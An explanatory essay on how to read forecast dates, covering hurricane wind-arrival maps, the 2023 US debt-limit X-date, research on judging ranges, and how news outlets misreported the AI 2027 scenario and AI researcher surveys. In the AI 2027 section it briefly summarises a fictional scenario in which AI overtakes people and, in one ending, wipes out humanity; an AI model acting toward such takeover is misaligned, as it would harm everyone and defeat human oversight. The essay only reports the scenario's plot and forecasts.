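Statisticians have known this result since at least the 1970s. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives it for someone buying protection against an uncertain quantity, and mentions electricity grid operators, who must decide how much power to hold in reserve. Other kinds of loss call for other summaries of a forecast. According to *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), the mean is best if the loss grows with the square of the error, and the mode is best if every error, however small, causes the same loss. Small and large errors rarely cause the same loss, so the mode, or "most likely year", is seldom the one to plan by.

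If L is nine times E, being ready by late 2030 has an expected cost of about 15 times E, against 33 times E for being ready by the median date. But someone who chooses late 2030 will be early nine times out of ten, by about 16 years on average, so sensible precautions will usually look like false alarms afterwards.

The rule also works if the event may never happen, because it only compares each date with a slightly later one. If the chance of "never" is 20% and L is less than a quarter of E, the best plan is not to prepare at all, because F(t) stays below the level the rule requires. When L is nine times E, the rule picks the 10th percentile date, which the chance of "never" barely moves.

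The rule assumes that costs grow steadily with time. But a storm that destroys an unprotected house does the same damage whether the shutters were due to go up an hour later or a week later. For a one-off loss like that, the decision depends on the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the loss is 20 times the cost of a year's readiness, being ready is worthwhile once that chance reaches 5%, which is in early 2030 in the invented forecast. In both cases, the result is a date to finish by, so a five-year project has to start five years earlier.

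### Two arrival times for one storm

Forecasters can make this easier by publishing an early date and a central date together, each with its probability. The US National Hurricane Center's *Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* (2019) describes two maps that do this for when sustained tropical-storm-force winds could reach each place. The maps cover the arrival of these winds because preparing usually becomes too dangerous once they begin.

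There is at most a 1-in-10 chance that the winds begin before the "earliest reasonable" arrival time. The Center recommends this time to people with a low tolerance for risk, who should ideally finish preparing by then. The winds are equally likely to arrive before or after the "most likely" arrival time, so despite its name it is a median, not a mode. The Center suggests it for people who are willing to risk being caught unprepared.

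By the rule above, the early time suits someone for whom being an hour late is at least nine times as bad as being an hour early, and the median suits someone for whom they are equally bad. The Center doesn't give any such ratios, but it leads with the early time, which seems right for evacuations.

The times come from a model that builds 1,000 plausible versions of the storm from the official forecast and the errors in past forecasts. The Center gives times for any place with at least a 5% chance of these winds in the next five days. Where the chance is only 5%, it can't reach 50% by any date, so the "most likely" time must be conditional on the winds arriving. If the early time is conditional in the same way, the chance of winds there before that time is only about 0.5%, and somebody whose costs are nine to one needn't prepare. The Center also offers versions of both maps that show the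 overall chance of the winds, so users can take it into account.

These maps were a response to a misreading of the Center's other forecasts. *Development of a National Hurricane Center Product* (Berg, DeMaria and colleagues, 2017) explains that most decision makers had worked out a single arrival time from those forecasts, ignoring the uncertainty in the storm's track and size. If the storm then sped up or grew, they had less time than they thought. The maps went into regular use around 15 May 2018 (National Weather Service, *Service Change Notice 18-39*, 2018).

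### The US debt limit in 2023

With the debt limit, it was much harder to tell whether people were being cautious or had misread the forecast. Congress caps how much the US government can borrow. When the debt reaches the cap, the Treasury can keep paying its bills for a while with cash and special accounting measures. The X-date is the day these run out.

The debt reached the cap in January 2023. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen gave Congress an estimate of the X-date in a letter on 1 May (U.S. Treasury, 2023). She updated the estimate in three more letters that month, each titled *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen Sends Letter to Congressional Leadership*.

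| Letter | When the money runs out | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | "by early June, and potentially as early as June 1" | The date could be "a number of weeks later" |
| 15 May | "likely" by early June, potentially 1 June | The date could be "a number of days or weeks later" |
| 22 May | "highly likely" by early June, potentially 1 June | Income and spending could vary |
| 26 May | By 5 June | Nothing mentioned |

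In these letters, the early bound was only a few days before the central estimate. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Projects Debt Limit X Date Could Arrive* (2023) gave a much wider range, from early June to early August. The CBO (2023), Congress's budget office, saw a "significant risk" that the money would run out in the first two weeks of June. But if it lasted until 15 June, quarterly tax payments and further accounting measures would probably let the government keep paying its bills until at least the end of July.

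The forecast therefore had two peaks with a gap between them, which makes a central date almost useless. If the chance of running out before 15 June was 55%, the median date was in the first half of June, but if the chance was 45%, the median was probably at the end of July or later. Slightly higher tax receipts could have moved the median by six weeks while barely changing the early bound.

The early bound was the sensible date for Congress to work to, and arguably even that was too late. GAO's *Debt Limit* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, warns that a default could cause a financial crisis. It also says the Treasury can't spend new money as soon as Congress raises the limit, because announcing, holding and settling a debt auction usually takes several days to a week. The X-date can also move earlier, as it did in 2015, when weak tax receipts moved it from 5 November to 3 November.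 The Bipartisan Policy Center therefore urged Congress to act before the start of the center's projected range.

Acting early didn't have the same downside for everyone, though. Republicans had vowed not to raise the debt limit unless President Biden agreed to budget cuts (Fortune, 2023), so settling early would have weakened their bargaining position. They could have fully accepted Yellen's forecast and still preferred a later date.

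Yellen herself blurred the difference between the forecast and the date to act by. Wright and Graef, in *Janet Yellen reaffirms June 1 as hard deadline*, quote her telling NBC on 21 May that the money could run out "possibly as soon as June 1", and then calling that "a hard deadline". This is defensible as advice to Congress, which can need a firm deadline even when the date the money runs out is uncertain, but it is wrong as a forecast, because six days earlier she had written that the money might last weeks longer. According to the Washington Examiner's *Janet Yellen says ‘hard deadline’ for US to breach debt ceiling*, she added that Wall Street forecasters agreed with her. They also expected early June, but the banks' estimates two days later were mostly for 7 or 8 June.

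Some of the reporting did misread the forecast. *US on track for June 1 default without debt ceiling hike* (Lawder and Shalal, 2023) reports Yellen's caveat about later dates, but its headline presents her early bound as the expected date of default. Thirty-five conservative Republicans made much the same mistake in a letter reported by Talking Points Memo's *House Freedom Caucus Demand Yellen 'Show Her Math' On June 1 X-Date* (2023). They complained that she had "arbitrarily declared" 1 June "to be the date of a debt ceiling breach", when she had called it only a possible date. Their demand to see the calculations was reasonable, however.

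Treating the early bound as a deadline also made an ordinary revision look like a concession. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had said that the Treasury was "hedging now and opening the door to move that date back", and Speaker Kevin McCarthy had said that "Janet Yellen picks the deadline" (Edgerton and House, 2023, *House Republicans mock Janet Yellen’s ‘Ouija board’ on the X-date*). When Yellen revised her estimate to 5 June, the Associated Press headline was *Yellen says debt ceiling deadline is extended to June 5* (Mascaro, Kim and Freking, 2023). The new date was still an estimate of when the Treasury would run short of money. In its letter of 26 May, the U.S. Treasury explained that the government could make more than $130 billion of payments on 1 and 2 June, but would then have too little left for the $92 billion due in the week of 5 June.

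"Congress must act by 1 June" is weak evidence that the speaker misread the forecast, because a cautious person who expected the money to last until August could have said it too. To tell the difference, someone would have to ask the speaker when the money would probably run out.

Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent, avoided most of this confusion in 2025 by giving two dates. He told Congress that there was a "reasonable probability" of the money running out in August, and asked it to raise the limit by mid-July, before its summer break (Fortune (2025)).

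### When the early date passes and nothing happens

The government was still paying its bills on 1 June 2023, and Biden signed a suspension of the debt limit two days later. By then the Treasury's cash was at its lowest level in more than five years, according to BNN Bloomberg. That makes the warnings look reasonable, but we can't know whether the money would have run out on 5 June, because Yellen's estimate assumed that Congress wouldn't act, and it did. When a warning leads people to prevent an event, the event won't happen on the forecast date even if the forecast was right.

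In 2021 the Treasury gave 15 December as a potential X-date, and Congress raised the limit on the 16th without a default. This doesn't show that such dates are safe to ignore. The GAO found that in six of the 12 standoffs between 2011 and 2023, Congress acted only within days of the projected date, so an estimate that was slightly too late could have led to a default.

For events that nobody can prevent, the passing of an early date is easier to interpret. If the event in the invented forecast hasn't happened by late 2030, the forecaster should drop the 10% of outcomes in which it had and scale up the rest. The new median date is the one by which the original forecast gave a 55% chance, because that splits the remaining 90% in half. The same calculation works for any later date:

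| The event hasn't happened by | New 10th percentile date | New median date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 (original forecast) | late 2030 | start of 2039 |
| Late 2030 | mid-2032 | mid-2040 |
| Mid-2032 | end of 2033 | late 2041 |
| Start of 2039 | mid-2040 | start of 2049 |

If the 10th percentile date passes without the event, the median moves later by less than a year and a half. The median wait still shrinks, from 12 years at the start of 2027 to under ten. If the original forecast gave a 20% chance that the event would never happen, that chance rises only to about 22%.

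A forecaster who updates like this would publish an early date of late 2030, then mid-2032, then the end of 2033. Anyone who sees only the early dates will think the forecaster keeps pushing the date back to avoid being wrong, though each new date follows from the original forecast and the fact that the event hasn't happened yet.

If a date passes without the event happening, that can still count against a forecast, depending on how likely the forecaster thought the event was by then. Suppose a reader starts out equally confident in the invented forecast, which gives a 10% chance by late 2030, and a rival that gives 50%. If nothing has happened by then, the reader should be 64% confident in the invented forecast, because it gave that result a 90% chance and the rival gave it 50%. If the rival had instead given the event a 2% chance, confidence in the invented forecast should fall from 50%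 to 48%. So a reader who mistakes late 2030 for the median date will think the forecast has failed seriously, when there is hardly any evidence that it has.

### Judging a range by its limits

People also tend to show a boundary effect, which means they judge a range forecast right or wrong by whether the outcome fell inside the range, however the forecaster set the limits. In five experiments reported in *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) asked people who knew the outcome how correct forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions had been.

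In the clearest test, 248 Americans judged forecasts from two geologists. One geologist gave a 50% chance that floodwater would reach 4–7 km from a river, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would reach 2–9 km. Both could have held the same beliefs and reported ranges of different widths. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all distances inside the wide range but outside the narrow one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they rated the wide forecast 6.06 on average and the narrow one 3.17.

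In another experiment, 170 Norwegian students preferred a wide range that contained the outcome to a narrow one that missed it, even though the narrow forecast's most likely value was closer to the outcome. Those who were better with numbers distinguished between the two more sharply. Another 180 students, given a forecast that a lake would rise by 20–60 cm, rated it about equally correct whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, but much less correct if it rose by 70 cm.

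Teigen and colleagues don't claim that these judgements are mistakes, since there is no agreed way to grade a range against one outcome. But forecasters who publish wide ranges benefit from them. If the event in the invented forecast happened in 2031, people would probably call its 50% range wrong and its 80% range right. A fairer test is to check, over many ranges from one forecaster, whether about half of the 50% ranges and about four-fifths of the 80% ranges contained the outcome.

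The effect weakened when a forecast used "can". In the last experiment, 195 students filled in the rise in the lake that one expert would call "most likely", usually choosing 40 cm, and the rise that another would say "can" happen, usually choosing 60 cm. After a rise of 70 cm, above the top of the range, they still rated the "can" forecast as fairly correct. After a rise of 40 cm, they thought the "most likely" forecast was better, though both forecasts described the same range. If people judge dates in the same way, "could happen as early as 2030" will look like a poor forecast when the event comes in 2039, the median date.

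### Why the events that have happened came early

Counting only the events that have already happened can also mislead anyone checking a forecaster's record. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, considers questions such as "Will this happen by 2030?" while 2030 is still in the future. If the event happens early, the question is recorded as a yes, but otherwise it stays open and isn't counted. The record therefore has too many early events, which makes even good forecasters' probabilities look too low.

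Lehmann showed this by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low until every question had reached its closing date.

The effect also appears in real data. Lehmann analysed forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, for all 2,018 yes-or-no questions with known answers in August 2024. Only 35 had later closing dates. Including them raised the rate at which events happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. These questions could only raise the rate, because all 35 events had to have happened to be in the data, but the increase is notable given that they made up less than 2% of the total. Metaculus corrects for this in its published record.

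The bias can be far larger when most of the dates are decades away. If 100 unrelated events each had the same probabilities as the invented forecast, about 11 would happen by the end of 2030, all at least eight years before their median dates. Someone who looked only at those 11 would conclude that the forecaster expects everything far too late. Someone who looked only at the 10th percentile dates would make the opposite mistake and think the forecaster alarmist, because about 90 of the 100 dates would pass without the event.

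Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose closing date is still in the future, even if the answer is already known. That could mean waiting decades, so he would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year. A checker could then compare how many of the 100 events had happened by the end of 2030 with the 11 that the forecaster expected.

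## Checking the AI 2027 scenario against what was reported

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI, is a detailed story about AI overtaking people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released it on 3 April 2025 together with the forecasts behind it. In the story, AI takes over coding in 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It then speeds up the company's research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every mental task, follows within about a year. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

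In January 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that the group had pushed its date back. The group objected that the outlets had compared the wrong numbers. To judge that objection, readers need to know which statistic the year 2027 represented and which event it referred to.

### What 2027 stood for

The year 2027 started out as a median. When the team began its first draft in January 2024, its leader, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The group now uses a stricter test, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Co-author Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

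Kokotajlo's median then changed to 2028 in February 2025, before the story came out, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). He mainly credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that AI would still have a long way to go after mastering the benchmarks.

The team kept the old year anyway. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, announced it in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote there that they kept the year because 2027 was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely and because "it would be annoying to change".

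No author's median was 2027 on the day of publication. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander wrote that the others, himself included, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s", and his post gives nothing more specific for the remaining two authors, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. In November 2025 the group added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been "our modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were somewhat later. "Our" may be a slight overstatement, since Alexander had described 2027 as Kokotajlo's modal year.

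The forecasts released with the story dated a narrower event, the arrival of a superhuman coder. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines this as a system that lets a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast. One model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would master a research benchmark, and then how long it would take to get from there to real work. The forecasters also gave an overall date that allowed for things the models left out. The table combines figures from the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) and *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a commentary from the forecasting firm FutureSearch. It shows the medians from April 2025, with 80% ranges in brackets:

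| Forecaster | Task-length model | Benchmark model | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) |
| FutureSearch, three forecasters | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The date ranges in the group's forecasts began in 2025 or 2026, so 2027 was not their early bound. Only the overall forecast from FutureSearch, whose forecasters didn't write the story, had 2027 as its early bound. The task-length model did have a median of 2027, but the group corrected that model in May 2025, and Lifland's median from it moved to 2029.

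Alexander also suggested thinking of the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", which would mean a roughly one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. This is compatible with 2027 being the most likely year. In the invented forecast used earlier, the curve peaks when the event has only an 18% chance of having happened.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The group has revised its forecasts several times since April 2025, and it hasn't always led with the same milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for when an AI company will have an automated coder, meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The newest forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is for a superhuman AI researcher. A company with one would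 rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
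| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's dates for the automated coder come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group confirms that his forecast moved about as much as Kokotajlo's.

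Both men's dates got later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Anyone who overlooks the second column will misjudge the size of these changes. Kokotajlo's December 2030 date for AGI is two and a half years after his mid-2028 date for an automated coder, but his median for the coder moved by only about a year and a half.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become "slightly shorter" and that they felt somewhat more confident, because they could now also extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue.

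The November revision was much larger, and its biggest cause was a report by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

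Much of this rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score on a combined set of benchmarks has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. The 80% figure was openly a guess. METR's public report omits most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions.

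The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far less ability than the benchmarks suggest. He says the length of the real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario projected.

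### The stories about a delay

The January stories followed the AI Futures Project's release of a new model at the end of December. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Visitors could run the new model on a website, which showed the results for Lifland's settings by default.

In its clarification, the AI Futures Project accused several outlets of comparing its old modal year with a date from this website. That date came from running the model once with every uncertain input set to its median value, so it was neither a mode nor a median. To find a median date, the group runs the model many times with different inputs and takes the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone, which can differ significantly from the single-run date. The group also complained that the outlets had presented Lifland's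 settings as Kokotajlo's view, and that some had implied the group was once confident about 2027.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly gave 2027 as the old forecast's "most likely year" for AI to automate coding. It then made the comparison that the group objected to, reporting that the new model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, with "about a three-year delay". But it attributed the new dates to the group's model, not to Kokotajlo personally, and quoted him as expecting "around 2030". It also quoted his remark that the group's timelines were already "longer than 2027 when we published", so a careful reader should have realized that 2027 was the wrong starting point.

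The three-year figure is also more defensible than the group implied. For a superhuman coder, the April 2025 models had medians of 2027 and 2028 on Lifland's settings. The group itself had announced a shift of three to five years, so three years was at the low end of how much the model had changed. The authors' own beliefs had moved less. Lifland's overall median for coding went from 2030 to early 2032, although the two dates are for slightly different milestones.

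The comparison is much more misleading for superintelligence. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, but going from the end of 2027 to 2034 for superintelligence looks like a delay of more than six years.

Many other reports were based on *The Guardian*'s article. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that follows it closely, says that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that some of the team had later dates in mind. If *The Guardian* printed both points, the accusation that it implied confidence in 2027 is unfair to the body of the article. The other two complaints are better supported. Antena 3 says that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, but his own median for an automated coder was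 late 2029.

Details changed as other outlets repeated the story. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), 2027 is no longer the most likely year, and the scenario is only one of several possibilities. In the darker ending, humanity dies out by the middle of 2030 according to HotNews.ro, but by the middle of the 2030s according to Antena 3. Antena 3 is probably wrong, since Alexander had written that AI could move against humans "as early as 2030".

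Some headlines gave 2027 as the date of human extinction. In the scenario, 2027 is the year of the coding breakthrough, and extinction follows about three years later in only one of the endings. The Croatian technology site Bug ran the headline *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* ("He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027"), referring to Kokotajlo, and the American magazine *Inc* ran a similar one. The headline of *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, from the Croatian outlet tportal, makes the same mistake, but the article correctly gives 2027 as the most likely year for autonomous coding and 2030 for the deaths.

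Two reports presented a central estimate as the earliest possible date, the opposite of the mistake in the headlines about the Atlantic currents. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), from Hungary, said that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s at the earliest. The Arabic-language site Arab48's *خبير ذكاء اصطناعي بارز يؤجل توقعاته حول "نهاية البشرية" بفعل الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence by 2034 "at the earliest". Anyone who believed this would have ruled out the earlier half of the forecast and been badly surprised by the group's November update.

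The summary on 凤凰网's page also misreports that update, saying that the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved five months earlier. The article itself explains that the five months come from comparing the AI-driven speed-up with the one in the scenario. When the group reproduced the scenario in its model, progress reached 1.7 times the historical rate around April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implied it actually did. The forecasts moved by much more than five months. Lifland's median, for example, went from about 2030 to 2027.

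The five months concern only how much AI speeds up AI research, but they are also easy to misread as evidence that AI in general is ahead of the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had graded a broad set of predictions about AI and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. These findings are compatible with the later one because the two measure different things.

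### Whether the title invited the mistake

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), Gary Marcus, a retired neuroscience professor and prominent critic of AI forecasts, blamed the scenario more than its readers. He wrote the article after Kokotajlo had described his timelines as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus considers the scenario fiction and thinks it has had far too much influence in Washington. He reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

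If Krishnan did feel misled, the title caused real harm. But Marcus misread the revision when he concluded that AGI is "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. A median of 2030 leaves a substantial chance of AGI before then. Like Qubit and Arab48, Marcus treated a central date as the earliest possible date.

Even people who share the authors' view of AI can object to the title. AI 2027 opens by calling itself "our best guess" and giving its goal as "predictive accuracy", so a reader would naturally take 2027 for the year the authors expected. No author's median was 2027, and the team had known for two months that Kokotajlo's wasn't. At launch, the scenario's page gave the later median only in a footnote, and the plain note about modes and medians came more than seven months later. The team kept the year partly for convenience. The AI Futures Project concedes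 that the comparison was "tricky" for its critics because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

At least one critic shared the journalists' misunderstanding. In the comments on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a post on LessWrong, one of the scenario's authors told him that he was basically just arguing that timelines are longer than 2027, and that "we actually all agree on that".

In the group's defence, a month-by-month story has to be set in a particular year, and the modal year is the one most likely to be right. Setting the story in 2031 to match Lifland's median would have meant choosing a year that Kokotajlo, the lead author, considered less likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis is worth working through even if it is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this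 to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Alexander said the team didn't feel safe ruling out such a fast scenario. That is also a good reason to describe one, since people may need to be ready well before the median date.

This convincingly defends the story but not the title. Readers of the whole scenario can learn that it is one of many possible futures, but people who hear only the title get a year with no such context. The team could have kept the story unchanged and put "our median is 2028 or later" under the title.

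The title of the group's latest update, published in November, has a similar problem. *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* hedges with "looks like" but leaves out the condition that nobody slows development down. "After all" suggests that the group had expected 2027. That was true of Kokotajlo until February 2025 but not of the group's published forecast, as the group had explained in January.

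The main error in the reports of a delay was treating a modal year as a median. The outlets usually called 2027 "most likely", which was correct, but then measured the delay from 2027 to a central date from the new model. The headlines about humanity ending in 2027 were further off, because their writers confused one milestone with another. None of these outlets mistook the early end of a range for the expected date, since the group's ranges for a superhuman coder started before 2027. A reader who took 2027 as the authors' expected date for AGI would have been off by about one year from Kokotajlo's median at publication and about four years from Lifland's.

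## Checking AI surveys, forecasting panels and company statements

Other AI forecasts cause different problems from AI 2027. A survey averages many people's answers, a panel may give a date that assumes AGI will arrive, and a chief executive may name a year without giving a probability. Readers still have to check what event each forecast describes, which statistic it reports, what condition it assumes and how others have worded it when repeating it.

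### What the survey and panel dates mean

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. They estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would become feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

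These percentages are average probabilities, not shares of researchers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three pairs of year and probability that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. The average probability reaches 50% in 2047. An average of 10% by 2027 could come from ten researchers who each gave 10%, or from one who gave 100% and nine who gave 0%.

The date also depends heavily on how the researchers asked. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the years. The other half got fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probabilities. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away (roughly 2040), and the second group's was 34 years away (roughly 2057). The published date weights the two groups equally, and Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate.

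The researchers also asked some respondents when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are about 70 years apart. One possible reason is that respondents were told to assume that nothing disrupts science only when asked about tasks. Another is that the question about occupations came after several about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. A reporter could accurately quote either date from the same survey and leave readers with very different impressions.

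AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents now give AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. They answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were 21 months old when published. About 10% of the researchers invited replied. Portfolio also reports a warning that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looked for respondents.

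The condition attached to a date matters even more in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a strong record on past questions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

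A person whose forecasts matched the panel's medians would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. That person's overall median would fall in the late 2050s, later than the conditional median, as in the invented forecast with a 20% chance of "never". This is only approximate, since the panel's figures are medians across different people.

The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it does. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", so changing the definition moved the date by about four years. The two groups therefore disagree less than the gap between Metaculus's 2028 and the panel's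 2050 suggests.

### How others repeated these dates

Many outlets covered the 2023 survey, including VentureBeat, Time (2024) and Computerworld (*AI pros are increasingly uneasy*). When a journal published the results, PYMNTS ran *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. MIT Technology Review had covered the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* is about a different panel, which MIT FutureTech questioned in late 2025.

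| Original forecast | Repetition | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey: 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, if science continues undisrupted | VentureBeat: "10% in just three years (by 2027) and 50% by 2047" | Nothing important; the sentence keeps the condition |
| Same survey: 10% by 2027 for "every" task | Time: "a 10% chance machines can outperform humans in almost every task by 2027" | "Every" became "almost every" |
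| Same survey: 10% by 2027 | Computerworld: "10% fear machines could surpass human capability in all tasks within three years" | A probability became a share of researchers |
| Same survey: 50% by 2047 | PYMNTS: "Could Arrive by 2047" | An even chance became a possibility |
| First survey: median dates with 50% intervals | MIT Technology Review: "The experts predict that AI will outperform humans in the next 10 years" at certain tasks | Medians became flat predictions |
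| Forecasting panel: median of 2050 if AGI comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's own heading: "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" | The link to the condition disappeared |
| MIT FutureTech panel: over 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 kinds of catastrophe | IDM: "Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030" | The end of the question's time window became the date of the danger |

Computerworld made the worst mistake in this table, although its article correctly describes the 50% chance further down. Some polls do produce shares of respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% thought it could appear within two years. Together they make up 46.6% of respondents, but this doesn't mean AGI has a 46.6% chance of arriving by 2028.

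Computerworld also asked Chris McComb of Carnegie Mellon University about the survey's dates. He called it "extremely" unlikely that AI could automate all occupations by 2037. The surveyed researchers gave that only a 10% chance, so he was at most somewhat more doubtful than they were. Anyone who mistook 2037 for their expected date would think he was contradicting them.

MIT Technology Review explained that the researchers had calculated medians, but then treated the dates as firm. Researchers use similar shorthand. Grace and colleagues call the 50% date "the expected date" when they compare their surveys, although their abstract gives the probabilities.

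The IDM headline shows how a date can enter the news without anyone having forecast it. The study's designers chose 2030 before the experts answered, and the experts gave only probabilities. If the question had been about 2035, that year would probably have been in the headline instead. The article includes the experts' estimate that the chance was more than 10%, but the headline leaves it out.

### What AI companies have said

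In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about "powerful AI", which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026", but that there were also ways it could take "much longer". That statement gives an early bound, but no late bound and no probability. He then set timing aside and assumed for the rest of the essay that powerful AI would come reasonably soon.

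On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan and summarized them on its website. In January 2026, Amodei published a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which gave another early date.

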